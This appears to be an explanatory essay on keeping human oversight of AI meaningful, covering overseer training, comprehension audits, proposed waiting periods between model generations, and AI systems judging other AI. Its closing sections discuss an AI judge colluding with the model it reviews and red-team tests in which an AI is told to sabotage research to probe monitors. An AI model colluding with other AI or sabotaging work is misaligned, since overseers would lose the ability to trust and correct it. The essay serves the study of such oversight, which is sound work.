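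Experts are also losing their lead over AI models. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) reports that people with doctorates answer about 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science. The strongest version of GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model of 2026 scores about 94%. The comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that fewer and fewer cases will be worth sending to a person.

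### Training overseers before the work arrives

Gaube and colleagues write that organisations have to assign people to oversight and train them. If people are trained before they are needed, 350 hours of study needn't delay anything. The Navy's Digital Tutor shows how well a purpose-built course can work, but it took more than three years to build, and a course about one particular AI system would be out of date by the time it was finished. Purpose-built courses are better for subjects that change slowly, such as statistics, network security and the design of experiments.

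Overseers also need a teacher who knows the answers. When an AI discovers something new, it may be the only possible teacher, so the overseer would have to learn from the system she is supposed to judge.

An overseer can still check what an AI teaches her if later events will show whether it is true. For example, an AI might tell her that a certain pattern in a data centre's records means a disk is about to fail. She can apply the rule to next month's records and count how many of the predicted failures happen. If her predictions are good, she has learned something useful, whatever the AI's reasons for teaching it. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could do a similar check by playing on from a position and seeing who came out ahead.

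If a lesson is about how an AI will behave when the stakes are real, the overseer can't check it in this way until it may be too late. Several AIs could teach her the same lesson separately so that she can look for disagreements, but systems trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

### How much understanding is enough

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues explain that the aim is to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove. The article doesn't specify how well overseers must understand a system. Overseers also need the power to act on the problems they recognise. Gaube and colleagues warn that without that power, oversight can create an illusion of control.

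Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding with which a person in a given role can still do three things:

- find contradictions and unsupported steps in an AI's output
- rebuild the reasoning behind the output under time pressure
- recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else

Being good at one doesn't make up for being bad at another. A person below the threshold is no longer overseeing anything, even though she can still click "approve".

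The threshold for overseeing AI is lower than full competence. A software developer doesn't have to remember the exact wording of commands, but must be able to reason about how a program could fail. Lin and colleagues want organisations to test this kind of reasoning without AI help, for instance by planting a bug for an engineer to diagnose or an error in a medical chart for a doctor to find. If a team can fix bugs only by handing them back to the AI, that is a sign it has fallen below the threshold.

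Lin and colleagues argue that oversight usually collapses suddenly. During routine work the AI makes up for whatever people have forgotten, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. This also answers the objection that more accurate AI makes human understanding unnecessary, since people get less practice at handling failures when failures are rare. The argument is plausible, but they don't show that there is a sharp threshold or measure where it lies, so each organisation would have to choose its own pass mark.

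If overseers fall short, the organisation can redesign the work, narrow their role or give the responsibility to people who can judge the work. Lin and colleagues object to blaming people for mistakes they had no means of catching. They also warn that measures to preserve understanding, such as asking people to explain their reasoning before they see the AI's answer, become a formality when managers reward only speed. They suggest saving these measures for new, uncertain or high-stakes work.

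### Making understanding a condition of release

Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to stop work that their staff don't understand. In the comprehension audits they propose, internal auditors pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and study it without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram.

The meeting might last up to ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display parts of the work, but not to answer questions. For each important point, at least one member must be able to answer the auditors' questions. The auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since.

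| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team could explain everything the auditors examined well enough | None, though the auditors may suggest improvements |
| Conditional pass | There was a gap in a less critical part | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | There was a serious gap in an important part | The company pauses the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use |
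| Repeated failures | Several audits of the same unit failed | The unit may not release anything, and the company withdraws affected releases |
| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't happen in time | The limits for a failure apply until it does |

A team can appeal to a review board, but the limits stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no punishment for failing, partly to give them less reason to cheat.

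At best, the audits would keep a company from moving faster than its staff can learn and give those staff a reason to keep up. They wouldn't make anyone learn faster. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to a machine. If a quarter of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

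Auditors also need to understand the work and should be as qualified as experts in the field. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, but only about 150 hours of the company's. Audits therefore need the same scarce people as oversight does.

Bodkin and colleagues discuss several other objections. They would eventually like the law to require the audits, because companies in a race may weaken them. Auditors who rely on a company for income or access may go easy on it, which is a reason for someone other than the company to choose them. Staff could become scapegoats for systems that nobody controls, so responsibility falls on the whole team.

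No company has tried the audits yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. If a pilot found few gaps, that result would not show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were bad at finding gaps.

A pass also doesn't mean the work is good. In one of the paper's invented examples, a team takes a shortcut to meet a deadline and still passes because it understands the part it has put off. The audits allow for the field's limited knowledge of why models behave as they do, so a team could pass every one and still build a model whose behaviour nobody can predict.

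### Waiting before the next model

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). His second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would include a speed limit, requiring a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models.

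Amodei first suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait.

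At 35 hours a week, 60 to 90 days allows 300 to 450 hours of study. That is about what a newcomer needs to reach 80% accuracy, and the period is long enough for her to review the material after three or four weeks, which helps her remember it. Fourteen days allows 70 hours, which might be enough for someone who already knows most of the field.

But the overseer could study the field at any time. What the wait adds is time to get to know the new model before the company builds on its work, including where it goes wrong and how its mistakes differ from the last model's. Nobody knows this on the first day, so researchers would have to spend part of the wait finding out before they could teach her. Meanwhile, somebody has to review the work the previous model keeps producing. Unless the company gives her time to study, she may learn nothing during the wait.

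*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies test each new model for at least 10 days before using it internally, rising to perhaps 90 because the problems of more capable models may take longer to appear. Even 90 days would be too short for overseers to reach 95% accuracy, which takes about 1,300 hours by the earlier estimate. A much longer delay might be enough. The post cites a suggestion by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that only AIs trained at least nine months earlier should help with AI research, which would allow nearly 1,400 hours of study.

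Some critics think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI will be beyond anyone's control after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company in this position should take any chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In total, 60-day waits delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and 14-day waits delayed it by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the best earlier AI, which is only slightly behind. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but if they are right, the longer waits would give overseers 18 extra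 weeks, about enough for one course like the Digital Tutor.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether AI companies should set the pace and police themselves, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow. Amodei opposes a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

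### Letting AI judge AI

AI judges don't need 350 hours of study, and they can read every change. They are also often more accurate than people. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker that was, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI is better than people at a task, adding people tends to make the result worse. Companies also have little choice but to use AI judges if their agents produce more than their staff can read.

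Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough. They think people should stay in charge until someone makes a strong safety case, which is a documented, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. They cite a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Even Recursive, a startup that wants AI to improve itself, acknowledges that making this safe is an unsolved research problem.

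AI judges may also share blind spots. Suppose one judge misses 10 of every 100 serious flaws. A second judge with the same miss rate but independent errors would miss only about one of those ten. But if the second judge learned from the same data and misses eight of the ten, its review adds little. A judge that is a copy of the model under review might even cooperate with that model.

Handing judgement over to AI may be hard to undo because, as the World Economic Forum warns, reviewers lose their first-hand command of the work. An organisation that relies on AI judges for several years may have nobody left who could take over from them.

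As a compromise, people could test the AI judge rather than check all the work it reviews. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, in which a company tells an AI to sabotage its research and sees whether its oversight systems detect the sabotage. The overseers would have to know how to design realistic sabotage and interpret the results, which probably takes less expertise than judging every experiment. But they can test only for the kinds of sabotage they think of. Another AI could invent subtler kinds, though someone would still have to understand those well enough to confirm that they do harm.
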